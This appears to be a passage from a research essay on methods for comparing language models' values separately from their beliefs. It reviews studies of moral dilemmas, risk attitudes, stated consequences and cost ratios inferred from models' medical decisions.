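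But a gap of 1.4 is large, more than the 1.0 that separates GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on the three attributes above. Two models that depart from the human profile in unrelated directions would typically be about √2 times as far from each other as from humans, so two models that are each 0.7 from humans would be about 1.0 apart. The bound guarantees similar weights only if both models are much closer to humans than any model in these studies.

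Choice noise also affects the distances. A model that chooses at random on every question has an AMCE of zero for every attribute, so its distance from humans equals the length of the human profile. bin Ahmad and Takemoto report rounded human values for eight of the nine attributes, which give a length of about 1.1. A model with exactly human weights that chose at random on 80% of the questions would therefore have a distance of about 0.9, and one that did so on 60% would have a distance of about 0.7. In principle, falling noise alone could produce the whole improvement between 100 billion and 1,000 billion parameters.

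This explanation is unconvincing for the large models, because their answers aren't noisy. GPT-4's effects for sparing people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were above 0.9, compared with roughly 0.6 for humans. GPT-4 differs from humans partly because it is more decisive than they are on average. If 80% of people always spare humans and 20% always spare pets, the average effect is 0.6, while a model that always sides with the majority scores 1.0.

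Noise can't explain the small models' results either. The fitted curve reaches 1.1 at about 10 billion parameters, so smaller models tend to be further from humans than random answers would be. A model can be that far away only if some of its effects run in the opposite direction from humans'. Llama 3.2's two smallest versions tended to spare pets over people, and the small Gemma 2 models tended to save the smaller group. Noisier answers would have brought such models closer to humans. I suspect that many of them misread the scenarios, as PaLM 2 apparently did, and that larger models do better partly because they read the scenarios correctly more often.

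Comparing the direction of the profiles, as well as the distance between them, would help separate these explanations. Suppose the average human has effects of 0.6 for people over pets and 0.4 for the law-abiding, while model A has 0.3 and 0.2, and model B has 0.6 and 0.04. Both models are 0.36 away from the human. A's profile points in the same direction as the human one, with a cosine similarity of 1, as we would expect of a model with human weights that answers half the questions at random. B's cosine similarity is 0.87, because its effect for the law-abiding is close to zero. Unlike fitted utilities, AMCEs have a meaningful zero (indifference), so the cosine doesn't depend on where a fitting program puts the zero.

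Takemoto has published all nine effects for every model, so a researcher could calculate the cosine between every pair of models and check whether it rises with model size. In the study, large models varied less in their distance from humans than small ones did. Takemoto offers two explanations, that large models are converging on a shared moral profile or that they are only becoming more consistent, and leaves the question open. If the cosine between large models from different developers rises with size, that would support the first. Because an AMCE can't exceed 1, this method can miss differences between models. If two models nearly always save the larger group, their effects for group size will be nearly equal even if one gives group size ten times as much weight as the other.

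### Lotteries with stated and unstated odds

Every death in the Moral Machine is certain. The consequences of a gamble are uncertain, but the question can still state the odds, so the models don't have to forecast anything.

Mazeika and colleagues ran the same test on lotteries in which the question gives the probability of each outcome. For the uncertain events described earlier, a model has to supply the probabilities itself. Again, a lottery's utility came closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities in larger models.

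When the odds are stated, this result suggests that a large model uses them roughly in proportion. But with either kind of lottery, the test compares a model only with itself. Two models with opposite values could both pass it perfectly, so passing it is not evidence that models share weights.

Comparing models with each other on both kinds of lottery would be more informative. If two models forecast differently, their utilities should be more similar when the question states the odds than when they have to guess them, and the size of the increase would indicate how much their forecasts differ. If more capable models have more similar preferences only because their forecasts are more alike, similarity should rise with capability on the lotteries with unstated odds and stay flat on the others. Even then, stated odds fix only how likely each outcome is, so a model that reads "a 50% chance of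 a carbon tax" still has to predict what the tax would do.

Passing the test also doesn't show how a model treats financial risk. As noted earlier, models' utilities for amounts of the same good are close to logarithmic. A model with logarithmic utility values an equal chance of $10 or $1,000 the same as a certain $100, although the gamble pays $505 on average. Such a model is *risk-averse*, meaning it accepts a lower average payoff in exchange for certainty. A *risk-neutral* model considers only the average payoff. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) defines a model's risk attitude as how it turns its beliefs in a given context into decisions, so the attitude can be measured even when those beliefs are inaccurate.

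### How much models dislike risk

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured this step for twelve models, seven open and five proprietary. Each question stated the expected return and standard deviation of two investment portfolios, so the model did not need to forecast the market. The returns ran from 2% to 18% and the standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The model had to answer with a single letter, A or B. For the open models, they read the internal scores the model gave each letter, and for the proprietary ones they repeated each question 20 times. They also swapped the order of the portfolios to cancel any bias towards one letter.

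They assumed that a model values a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as

$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

so $\beta$ is the weight on risk relative to the weight on return. A second number, $\kappa$, describes how strongly a difference in value changes the odds of choosing the better portfolio:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \kappa\,(V_A - V_B)$$

Estimating $\kappa$ and $\beta$ separately is an advantage over the Moral Machine distances, because a model that chooses less consistently has a lower $\kappa$ but not necessarily a different $\beta$. The estimates of $\kappa$ varied almost fortyfold, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B, so a comparison that ignored consistency would have been misleading.

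All twelve models were risk-averse, but $\beta$ varied nearly fourfold, from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. When $\beta$ is 0.0056, a portfolio that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% is as good as one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The fitted values imply that eight of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, would usually take the riskier portfolio, and four, including the larger GPT-4o, would usually take the safer one.

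Wang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models diverge. How far they diverge is less clear, because Buchanan and Foster also put the questions to the open models in two other wordings, with the same numbers. These are the estimates of $\beta$, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
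| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The three models that looked most risk-averse in the original wording are all small, and their estimates fell in both other wordings. The order of the models also changed, with a rank correlation to the original order of 0.14 for the compact list and 0.57 for the neutral sentences. Without those three models, the original estimates for the open models differ by a factor of only about 1.6. Some differences seem robust, since Gemma 2 9B was more risk-averse than Qwen3 14B in all three wordings. But the fourfold figure probably reflects the unsteadiness of small models more than differences in established weights.

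Newer models show a different pattern. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens, otherwise nothing, and a certain payment of 5 to 15 tokens. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. They measured the payment at which each model switched from the gamble to the certain payment. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, which is risk-averse, GPT-5.1 at 9.29, and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Because the payments rise in whole tokens, a risk-neutral model that took the certain payment in a tie would score about the same as GPT-5.6.

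Not every developer's models follow this trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other leading models, and its choices depended more on what the gamble was about. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was extremely risk-averse and often refused to choose. Opus 5's switching point also moved by up to 1.5 tokens when Mikaelson and colleagues showed all the certain amounts together instead of one at a time. The same change did not move the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

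Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models answer more consistently across wordings and subjects because they are more likely to calculate the expected value and choose the option where it is higher. Many leading models do this whatever the payoff, and even when the scenario includes a legal or moral constraint. If that is right, models may agree on these gambles because they follow the same procedure, treating each gamble as an arithmetic problem with one correct answer. Such models do share a weight on risk of about zero on these questions. That shared weight may not carry over to decisions where nobody supplies the numbers, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent. They also tested only gambles with even odds, not the small chances of disaster that matter most for safety.

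Like the portfolio study, their method also cannot separate a dislike of risk from having little use for extra tokens. Either could lead a model to prefer the certain payment. This matters less for comparing models than it might seem, since both reflect how the model weighs outcomes and not what it believes about the gamble.

### Agreement once the facts are given

Models still agree a good deal when the question states the facts, so shared beliefs probably don't account for all the similarity in their preferences. But the agreement is strongest where almost any sensible values would lead to the same choice. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models favoured it. Nearly all large models would save people before pets and more lives before fewer. When the trade-off is closer, models from different developers differ in how much weight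 they give a consideration, and sometimes in whether they count it for or against an option. They differ in this way over whether to save passengers or pedestrians and, to a lesser extent, over risk.

Answers are also least reliable on close trade-offs. Buchanan and Foster counted how often their seven open models chose the same position on the page after the two portfolios had swapped places. This never happened when one portfolio was better in both respects, but it happened in 14% of ordinary trade-offs and in 42% of those where the formula made the two portfolios equally good. Position therefore has the most influence on the questions that reveal most about a model's weights, so researchers have to ask these questions many times in both orders before they can attribute a difference to the weights.

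It is less clear whether greater capability makes weights more alike. Larger models come closer to the human profile in the Moral Machine, though probably in part because they understand the questions better. Successive OpenAI models have moved towards risk neutrality, but Anthropic's recent models have not, which suggests that developers' training choices also matter. Buchanan and Foster showed that training can easily set such a weight. They trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of $\beta$, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new questions. The longer run took about two and a half hours. Two developers could therefore give models that know the same facts very different attitudes to risk.

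## When a stated consequence does not fix the belief

The designs in the previous section assume that a model takes the figures in the question as true, infers nothing else from them and weighs them as it normally would. If any of these assumptions fails, beliefs affect the answers again, and the comparison may show a difference in values that doesn't exist or hide one that does.

### Doubting the statement

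Psychologists have found this problem in studies of people. Moral dilemmas often state outcomes as certain, for example that pushing a man off a footbridge will stop a runaway trolley and save five others. Ryazanov and colleagues (2018), in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, found that participants replaced such outcomes with their own estimates of what would probably happen, and that these estimates influenced their moral judgements. Someone who refuses to push the man may do so only because they doubt that his body would stop the trolley.

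When a model partly doubts a stated consequence, researchers will tend to underestimate how much it cares about that consequence. Suppose a question says that one policy prevents 200 deaths and requires a curfew, while another prevents 100 deaths and requires none. A model that would have guessed 150 deaths prevented for either policy, and moves halfway from its guess to the stated figure, expects 175 and 125, a gap of 50 rather than 100. If the model fully accepts that there will be a curfew, a researcher who uses the stated figures will conclude that it cares half as much about deaths, relative to freedom, as it really does.

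If a model's belief moves a share $\lambda$ of the way from its own guess to the stated amount, the researcher measures a weight of $\lambda w$ instead of $w$. If the model doubts every consequence equally, the ratio between any two weights is still correct because $\lambda$ cancels out. Doubting some consequences more than others distorts these ratios, and comparisons between two models are distorted when they doubt different consequences.

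Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing this in language models. They wrote two-step scenarios in which either of two starting states can lead to a good or a bad end state. Suppose a model gives the good end state a utility of 10 and the bad one 0. If the first starting state leads to the good end 70% of the time and the second 20% of the time, a model that values the starting states only for where they lead should give them utilities of 7 and 2. The researchers searched for the end-state values that best reproduced the model's utilities for all four states and measured the remaining error.

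For large models, this error was small when the probabilities were realistic but high when they were unrealistic, such as when hard work lowered the chance of promotion. If the odds in the example are swapped, the starting states should be worth 2 and 7. If a model still rates them 7 and 2, no choice of values for the end states can reproduce its ratings.

The description of the experiment does not settle whether the models read the unrealistic probabilities. If these were used only in the fitting, the high error shows that the models' own expectations about work and promotion resemble the realistic odds, but not whether the models would accept a statement to the contrary. If the models did read the unrealistic odds, their utilities did not reflect them. Disbelief would explain that, but so would liking hard work for its own sake, or expecting it to bring skill and respect even without a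 promotion.

Large models can use stated odds when nothing contradicts them, as they did with the lotteries. Background knowledge gives them no reason to think that an even chance of $100 or nothing is really 80 to 20, but a great deal of text suggests that hard work helps.

A researcher could measure how far a model accepts implausible odds by stating several versions of them. Let $G$ be the gap in utility between the good and the bad end, and $h$ the amount by which the model likes the first start for its own sake. The gap between the two starts is then

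$$u_1-u_2=\big[\lambda\,\Delta_{\text{stated}}+(1-\lambda)\,\Delta_{\text{prior}}\big]\,G+h$$

where $\Delta_{\text{stated}}$ is the stated difference in the chance of the good end and $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ is the difference that the model would have expected. With $G=10$, $h=0$ and a prior difference of 0.5, a fully trusting model that reads a stated difference of −0.5 has a gap of −5. A model that ignores the statement has a gap of +5, and one that goes halfway has a gap of zero, so it looks indifferent between working hard and not.

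A researcher who uses only one version of the odds can't tell these cases apart from differences in $h$. With several versions, the gap rises by $\lambda G$ for each unit of stated difference. The utilities of the two ends give $G$, so the researcher can work out $\lambda$. The researcher can then separate $h$ from the prior by asking what the model expects when the question states no odds.

### What else a statement implies

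A model that believes a statement may also draw further conclusions from it. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) named this problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Two versions of a question are *information equivalent* if they lead the reader to different beliefs only about the feature under study, not about the background. In their example, describing a foreign country as a democracy also changes where in the world respondents think it is.

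A stated death toll can also change what a model assumes about the situation. In one version of a question, a curfew will prevent 200 deaths a year, and in another it will prevent 20,000. The larger figure suggests a larger country and a national government acting in a war or an epidemic, while the smaller one might suggest a city council worried about drunk driving. A model that distrusts emergency powers may therefore rate the second curfew lower, although neither version includes an emergency.

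Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models give a weight of 1 to each death avoided and −1 to every 10,000 people under curfew. Model A assumes that 5,000 people live under the curfew for each death the curfew prevents, so it estimates that a million people are under curfew in the first version and 100 million in the second. Model B estimates a million in both.

| | Utility when 200 deaths are prevented | Utility when 20,000 deaths are prevented | Apparent weight per death |
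|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 − 100 = 100 | 20,000 − 10,000 = 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 200 − 100 = 100 | 20,000 − 100 = 19,900 | 1 |

Models A and B give a life the same weight. Model A seems to value a life half as much as model B does only because they infer different things about population.

Shared background beliefs can also make models' values look more alike than they are. Models that learned from the same news reports will tend to infer the same wars, governments and populations from the same death toll, so their reactions to it will be alike partly because of those shared beliefs. Stating the consequences was supposed to remove this influence. Drawing the levels at random does not remove it either, because the models make the inference after the draw.

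Stating the background helps. A researcher can specify in the question that both curfews cover a city of one million, that an elected council proposed them and that they end after three months. The researcher can also check for remaining differences by asking each model, after it reads one version, about features that the death toll should not affect, such as the size of the population or whether the country is at war. If the answers differ between versions, the versions are not equivalent. But no description can rule out every inference, and each added detail may prompt a new one. It is hard to imagine an elected council needing a curfew to prevent 20,000 deaths a year in a city of one million, so the model may go back to doubting the figure.

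### Drawing attention to one consequence

Stating a consequence can also change how much weight it gets in a decision, even when the statement adds no new belief. For example, a person deciding whether to report a colleague may already know that the colleague could lose her job, yet hesitate more after someone says so.

If the wording does this to every model, it can make their values look more alike. In the earlier example, two models had weights of (2, 1) and (1, 2) on harm avoided and freedom kept, and the cosine similarity between those weights was 0.8. If the question emphasizes harm and this triples the weight both models put on it, the weights become (6, 1) and (3, 2), and the cosine similarity rises to 0.91.

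Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, ran an early test of how stated consequences affect models' choices. They used two language models to write 1,730 dilemmas that set one value against another, such as truth against loyalty, along with good and bad consequences of each action. They then attached bad consequences to the action a model had chosen and good ones to the alternative, and counted how often the model switched. GPT-4o switched in 5.6% of dilemmas. Several other strong models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, switched in 9–10%, and the small Qwen2 7B switched in 31.9%.

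Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models lean towards deontology, the view that some acts are right or wrong regardless of their consequences. Their figures don't establish this. In one of the dilemmas, a woman finds out that her brother is cheating on his wife. If a model answers that she should urge him to confess, that answer presumably already takes into account that the marriage may end, so stating this consequence gives the model no reason to change it. A model would also keep its answer if it treated the added consequences as unlikely.

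Inattention is a less likely explanation. When told instead that the other value was more important, GPT-4o switched in 71.0% of cases, so it was evidently reading the prompt. But that prompt included what to prefer, and developers train models to follow instructions. A fairer test would compare consequences the model had already predicted with consequences that surprise it. Only the surprising ones should make a model that reasons well from its beliefs switch, and any switching in response to the predicted ones would be an effect of attention.

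In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas, once with only the two options and once with a bad consequence of each option. Models that gave usable answers to nearly all the dilemmas in both forms kept between 73% (Qwen3 VL 8B) and 91% (Grok 4.1) of their decisions. Gemma 2 9B kept 100% and GPT-OSS 20B kept 97%, but these figures cover only nine and 58 dilemmas respectively.

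Adding the consequence text changed about a tenth to a quarter of decisions, with a standard error of three or four points per model. Part of that is ordinary sensitivity to wording. Yuan and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two actions changed 4–8% of answers in four of the most consistent models. A control that adds irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the change is due to the consequences.

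The added facts also did not reliably bring models closer to people. Three human annotators chose an action before and after reading the consequences. With the consequences in the prompt, some models matched the majority choice the annotators made after reading a little more often and others less often, mostly within the margin of error. Qwen3 VL 8B fell from 78% agreement to 67%. The annotators did not move much closer to each other either. Each pair agreed on 65–68% of dilemmas before reading the consequences and 66–69% afterwards. So the annotators probably did not disagree mainly because they expected different results from the two actions, unless they kept relying on their own expectations after reading.

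Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured the effect of emphasis more directly. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader because that is the only way to save its hostages. GPT-4o wrote up to three variants of each dilemma. One spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, one describes the victims' distress, and one replaces strangers with family or friends. The final set had 302 dilemmas, 269 of them with a benefit variant. Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, in three question forms and both orders, so random variation in the models' choices should have little effect on the averages.

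Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, most by 5 to 15 percentage points. The benefit variant had the largest average effect, although it added only about ten words to the dilemma. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the benefit variant moved the answers by 8.3 points, less than distress (10.5) or closeness (12.2) did.

An average shift of ten points could come from a small shift in every dilemma, or from a complete reversal in one dilemma out of ten and no change in the rest. The second is worse for a comparison of weights, because the wording then determines the answer to some dilemmas.

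It is also doubtful that the benefit variant changes only attention. In the hostage case, it adds that killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang". The original implies the deaths but not the further crimes, so a model that then favours the killing more may be responding to new information. The distress variant is cleaner evidence because most readers would already assume that the hostages were frightened, and it adds only their terrified screams. This variant also shifted the models' judgements.

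Comparisons between models depend mostly on whether they all shift by the same amount. On average, models that strongly favoured keeping the rule moved about as far as undecided models, so ranking them by strictness would give largely the same order. But newer Llama and DeepSeek models moved more than their predecessors, while newer OpenAI and Anthropic models moved less. The measured gap between two developers' latest models therefore depends on whether the question mentions the benefit. Even stating only a probability can change the relative weights on bad outcomes implied by a model's decisions.

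Asking a model to disregard the emphasis does not reliably work. Sauter and Schirmer tried such an instruction on Llama 3.1 8B, and for the benefit variant it seems to have overcorrected, leaving the model more inclined to keep the rule than it was before the benefit was mentioned. It is safer to give every option the same number of consequences, matched in length and tone, so that each option gets equal emphasis.

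### What the text leaves unsaid

No question can state every consequence of an action. In one dilemma used by Shafiei and colleagues, a teacher sees a close friend and fellow teacher bullying pupils. If she stays silent, the bullying gets worse, a parent reports it and the school dismisses her for negligence. If she reports it, her friend faces the consequences, finds out who spoke up and ends the friendship. The dilemma leaves open whether the friend loses his job, whether the pupils recover and whether other teachers trust her afterwards. A model still has to guess, and its guesses may affect its answer more than the friendship does.

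These guesses inflate similarity when models share them. Suppose the stated consequences produce a variance of $S$ in each model's utilities and the unstated ones a variance of $R$, and that the two parts are independent. If the stated parts of two models' utilities correlate at $a$ and the unstated parts at $r$, the utilities as a whole correlate at

$$\frac{S\,a+R\,r}{S+R}$$

With $S=3$, $R=1$ and $a=0.5$, the correlation is about 0.38 if the models' guesses are unrelated and 0.60 if the guesses correlate at 0.9. The models weigh the stated facts in the same way in both cases.

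This is a reason to compare the estimated effects of the stated consequences rather than the utilities of whole options. Suppose a program draws the levels at random and the versions are information equivalent, meaning that the stated level does not change the model's guesses about everything else. Those guesses are then on average the same at high and low levels, so they add noise to the estimated effect but do not bias it. If a high death toll does change the model's guesses about the rest, the estimated effect also includes the effect of those changed guesses.

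Researchers sometimes try to rule out other consequences by adding that nothing else will change, but the model may doubt this too, and it is often very implausible. They can learn more by adding further consequences one at a time, such as the friend losing his job, and checking whether the model's choice changes. If it does not, the model either already expected that consequence or gives it little weight, and which of these is true does not matter when comparing the other weights.

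### Checks for a careful study

The simplest check is to ask the model, after it has chosen, what it expected to happen. Survey researchers call this a *manipulation check* because it tests whether the text changed the intended belief. But a model asked how many deaths a policy would prevent can just copy the number from the question. It is better to ask for something the text doesn't contain, such as how many of the promised 200 lives an audit five years later would confirm were saved. Asking this in a new conversation, with the same description but without the model's choice, gives the model less reason to defend that choice.

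Passing such a check is not enough, because models can hold the same belief and still decide differently. In their main experiment, Shafiei and colleagues kept a person's gender and race the same and changed only how the model learned them, from a plain label or by solving a logic puzzle. The models reported the puzzle's solution along with their decision, and nearly every readable solution was correct. Yet when the identity came from the puzzle, they switched to the option that harmed the person 4.4 percentage points more often, averaged over 13 models, but to the option that helped the person only 0.9 points more often.

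The size of this effect is uncertain. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 235B shifted in the person's favour instead. Across models, the direction was statistically reliable for only one of the eight groups, women. In a control experiment, most of the shift in the smaller open models came from the effort of solving the puzzle, while the shift in the leading models seemed to come from the missing label itself.

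If a model reacts less and less to each additional death as the stated toll rises, it may doubt the larger figures, or it may value preventing the thousandth death less than preventing the first. Stating the same tolls for a small town and for a country at war helps to distinguish these explanations, because large tolls are less plausible for the town. A model that doubts the figures should start reacting less at a lower toll for the town, whereas a declining value per death should produce the same pattern in both places.

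Invented settings, such as an imaginary island, remove much of the background knowledge that a model would otherwise use. They also reduce the chance that the model repeats a familiar answer. Sauter and Schirmer chose their source dilemmas partly because these are less widely discussed than trolley problems, though all but one of their models have knowledge cutoffs after the source's release. However, a model may treat an artificial question as an exercise with a correct answer. Running the same trade-offs in real and invented settings shows how far the estimated weights depend on the setting.

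Finally, a study can state the same facts in several versions, with the benefits first or last, as deaths or as survivors, in full sentences or as a list. It can then compare the differences between models with how much each model's answers vary across versions. If two models differ by eight points on a question and a paraphrase moves either of them by ten, the difference is weak evidence that they weigh the outcomes differently.

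The versions can also reveal when models react to wording in the same way. A researcher can correlate model A's answers to one version with model B's answers to another, so that the effect of a phrase that sways both models no longer counts as agreement. Spearman's correction can then adjust for unstable answers, using each model's correlation with itself across versions as the measure of its reliability.

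## Asking for beliefs and estimating weights from choices

A researcher can ask each model what it expects, rather than telling it the facts, and then estimate which weights on those expectations would explain its choices. This avoids giving the model invented figures that it might doubt. Economists developed this method to study people.

### Measuring what people expect

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that this fails when people are unsure what will result from their choices, because many combinations of expectations and preferences lead to the same choice. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money with a responder. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as a sign that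 people care about fairness.

Manski imagines six types of proposer. Some are selfish and want the most money for themselves, while others are fair-minded and want the product of the two payoffs to be as large as possible. Each type also has one of three expectations about the responder. If the sum is $100, they make these offers:

| Expected chance that the responder accepts | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
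|---|---|---|
| 50% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% for half | $25 | $50 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% for half | $50 | $50 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% for the whole sum | $50 | $67 |

In the first row, the selfish proposer has a 75% chance of keeping $75, which is worth $56.25 on average, more than a certain $50. But four of the six types offer half, so we can't tell from an even offer whether the proposer is fair.

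A researcher could ask each proposer how likely the responder is to accept $25. The answers would be 75%, 33% and 25%, so the researcher could tell the three expectations apart. The researcher could then infer the proposer's preferences from the offer in the first and third rows, but not in the second, where both types offer half. Asking for beliefs therefore identifies preferences only if proposers with different preferences would also make different choices.

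Economists had usually avoided the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds this implausible, since people who try to predict the effects of their choices face the same difficulties as the economists who study them. Surveys support him. Men in one US survey put their chance of being burgled in the next year at 16% on average, but only 5% of the men in the following year's sample reported a burglary. If a man buys an expensive lock because he thinks the risk is 16%, an economist who assumes the man knows the true figure of 5% will conclude that he dislikes burglary about three times as much as he does.

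For this purpose, people only have to report the expectations they act on, even if those expectations are inaccurate. Manski adds that a researcher with data on both expectations and choices still needs assumptions about preferences that can't be tested with those data, such as which consequences matter to people and how they combine.

### From two questions to a cost ratio

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues apply the same idea to language models that make medical decisions. They describe a patient and ask the model for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they give the same description and ask whether the model can decide if the condition is present, and what it would decide if it had to. From the answers, they determine whether the model diagnoses the condition, rules it out or defers.

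Each action has an expected cost, which depends on the reported probability $p$ and on three unknown costs:

$$L_{\text{diagnose}}=(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}},\qquad L_{\text{rule out}}=p\,C_{\text{miss}},\qquad L_{\text{defer}}=C_{\text{defer}}$$

A *multinomial logit*, a standard model of choice in economics, then turns these expected costs into the probability of each action $a$:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{-L_a/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-L_{a'}/\beta}}$$

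The sum runs over all three actions. Actions with lower loss are more likely, and $\beta$ sets how noisy the choices are. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the model almost always takes the action with the lowest loss, and when $\beta$ is very large, it chooses nearly at random.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reports a 30% probability of illness, its losses are 3 for a false alarm, 6 for a miss and 1.5 for deferring, and $\beta$ is 1.

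| Action | Expected cost | Probability that the model takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 24% |
| Rule out | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 32% |
| Defer | 1.5 | 44% |

Given the reported probabilities and the decisions, a program searches for the weights that make the model's decisions across all patients as likely as possible. The relative weights can be inferred from the probability at which the model is equally likely to choose either of two actions. Here, it is equally likely to diagnose or rule out when a patient's probability is one third, so it must weigh a miss twice as heavily as a false alarm. With weights of 6 for a miss and 3 for a false alarm, the expected losses are equal, since ⅓ × 6 and ⅔ × 3 are both 2.

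Doubling all three costs and $\beta$ leaves every probability in the table unchanged, so Yamin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and report only the ratios of the other costs to that of a false alarm, here 2 for a miss and 0.5 for deferring. These *implied cost ratios* separate weights from choice noise, as Buchanan and Foster's estimates of risk aversion do. A second model with fitted costs of 6, 12 and 3 would have the same ratios, but it would defer on the same patient 54% of the time instead of 44% because it chooses more consistently.

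The formula assumes that a correct decision has zero loss and that deferring has the same loss whether or not the patient is ill. The first assumption is harmless, since only differences between actions affect a choice. The second is less safe, because sending a patient for more tests may do little harm if she is healthy and a lot if she is having a heart attack. A model that takes this into account won't fit the formula perfectly, even if its choices are entirely consistent.

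### Trying to estimate everything from the choices

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, shows how much a researcher loses by not asking for beliefs. The study fits a similar formula, but fixes the scale of the utilities and estimates how closely the choices follow expected utility. This *sensitivity* is zero for an agent that chooses at random and grows without limit as the agent gets closer to always choosing the best option. The study must also estimate the agent's beliefs and utilities from the choices alone.

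In simulations with known true values, the program recovered the sensitivity well but determined very little about the beliefs and utilities, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Adding choices between gambles with stated odds can in principle determine the utilities. But when Helzner added these gambles while keeping the total number of choices the same, the range of plausible utilities narrowed by less than 1%.

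A common check of such programs would not have revealed the problem. It simulates many data sets and tests whether the estimated ranges contain the true value as often as they should. Helzner's program passed this check for each quantity separately, because even very wide ranges can contain the true value at the expected rate. So a study that infers both what a model believes and what it wants from a few hundred choices can pass this check even if we learn almost nothing about either.

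### How well the fitted costs describe the decisions

Yamin and colleagues ran their method on four tasks: detecting structural heart disease and diabetes from patients' records, and assessing fever and colic in children. They tested DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's GPT-5, using two settings for how much GPT-5 reasons before answering.

For each configuration, the researchers calculated how often its decision was the action with the lowest expected cost, given its reported probability and its fitted costs. They repeated this with costs the model itself suggested, once for the condition in general and once for the particular patient.

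| Configuration | Fitted costs | Suggested costs, general | Suggested costs, this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions of three of the configurations much better than the suggested costs do. For Llama, they are less than one percentage point better than the costs it suggested for each patient. The comparison also favours the fitted costs, because the program chose them to reproduce these same decisions.

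The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how varied the decisions were. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs in 98.6% of the diabetes cases. Any model that gives nearly every patient the same answer can score that high, whether or not it weighs costs. A better baseline would be the share of decisions correctly predicted by always guessing the model's most common action.

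### Priorities that models declare

Models usually suggested a higher cost for a miss, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models can't accurately describe the goals behind their own decisions. Their question doesn't quite test this, because it asks the model to help design a decision support system and to say what the relative costs "should be". A doctor might recommend that a hospital treat a miss as twenty times worse than a false alarm and still act on a ratio of five. She would be failing to follow her own advice, but she could still know what ratio she acts on.

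Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ask models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two software tools, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In the same answer, the model names the attribute that mattered most to its choice. For drugs, the attributes are efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model has to pick the drug that will help a patient most over five years.

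Freedman and Toni fit a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems, which gives every attribute a coefficient. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its coefficient multiplied by the difference in levels between the two options. Suppose efficacy has a coefficient of 0.8 and drug A is two levels better on it, while safety has a coefficient of 1.2 and drug B is one level better. Efficacy then contributes 1.6 towards A and safety contributes 1.2 towards B. The regression predicts A, with efficacy as the main driver of the choice, even though one level of safety counts for more than one level of efficacy.

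Across eight model settings, the regression predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new problems. The attribute the model named was the main driver in 61.0% of cases. Asking the model in a new conversation to score how decisive each attribute was gave almost the same agreement, 61.3%.

The 61% is easy to misread because the most agreement one could expect is about 80%. About a fifth of the time, the model makes a different choice from the one the regression predicts. It then normally names an attribute that favours the option it chose, and that attribute can't be the main driver of the predicted choice. When the choices match, the named attribute is the main driver roughly three times in four.

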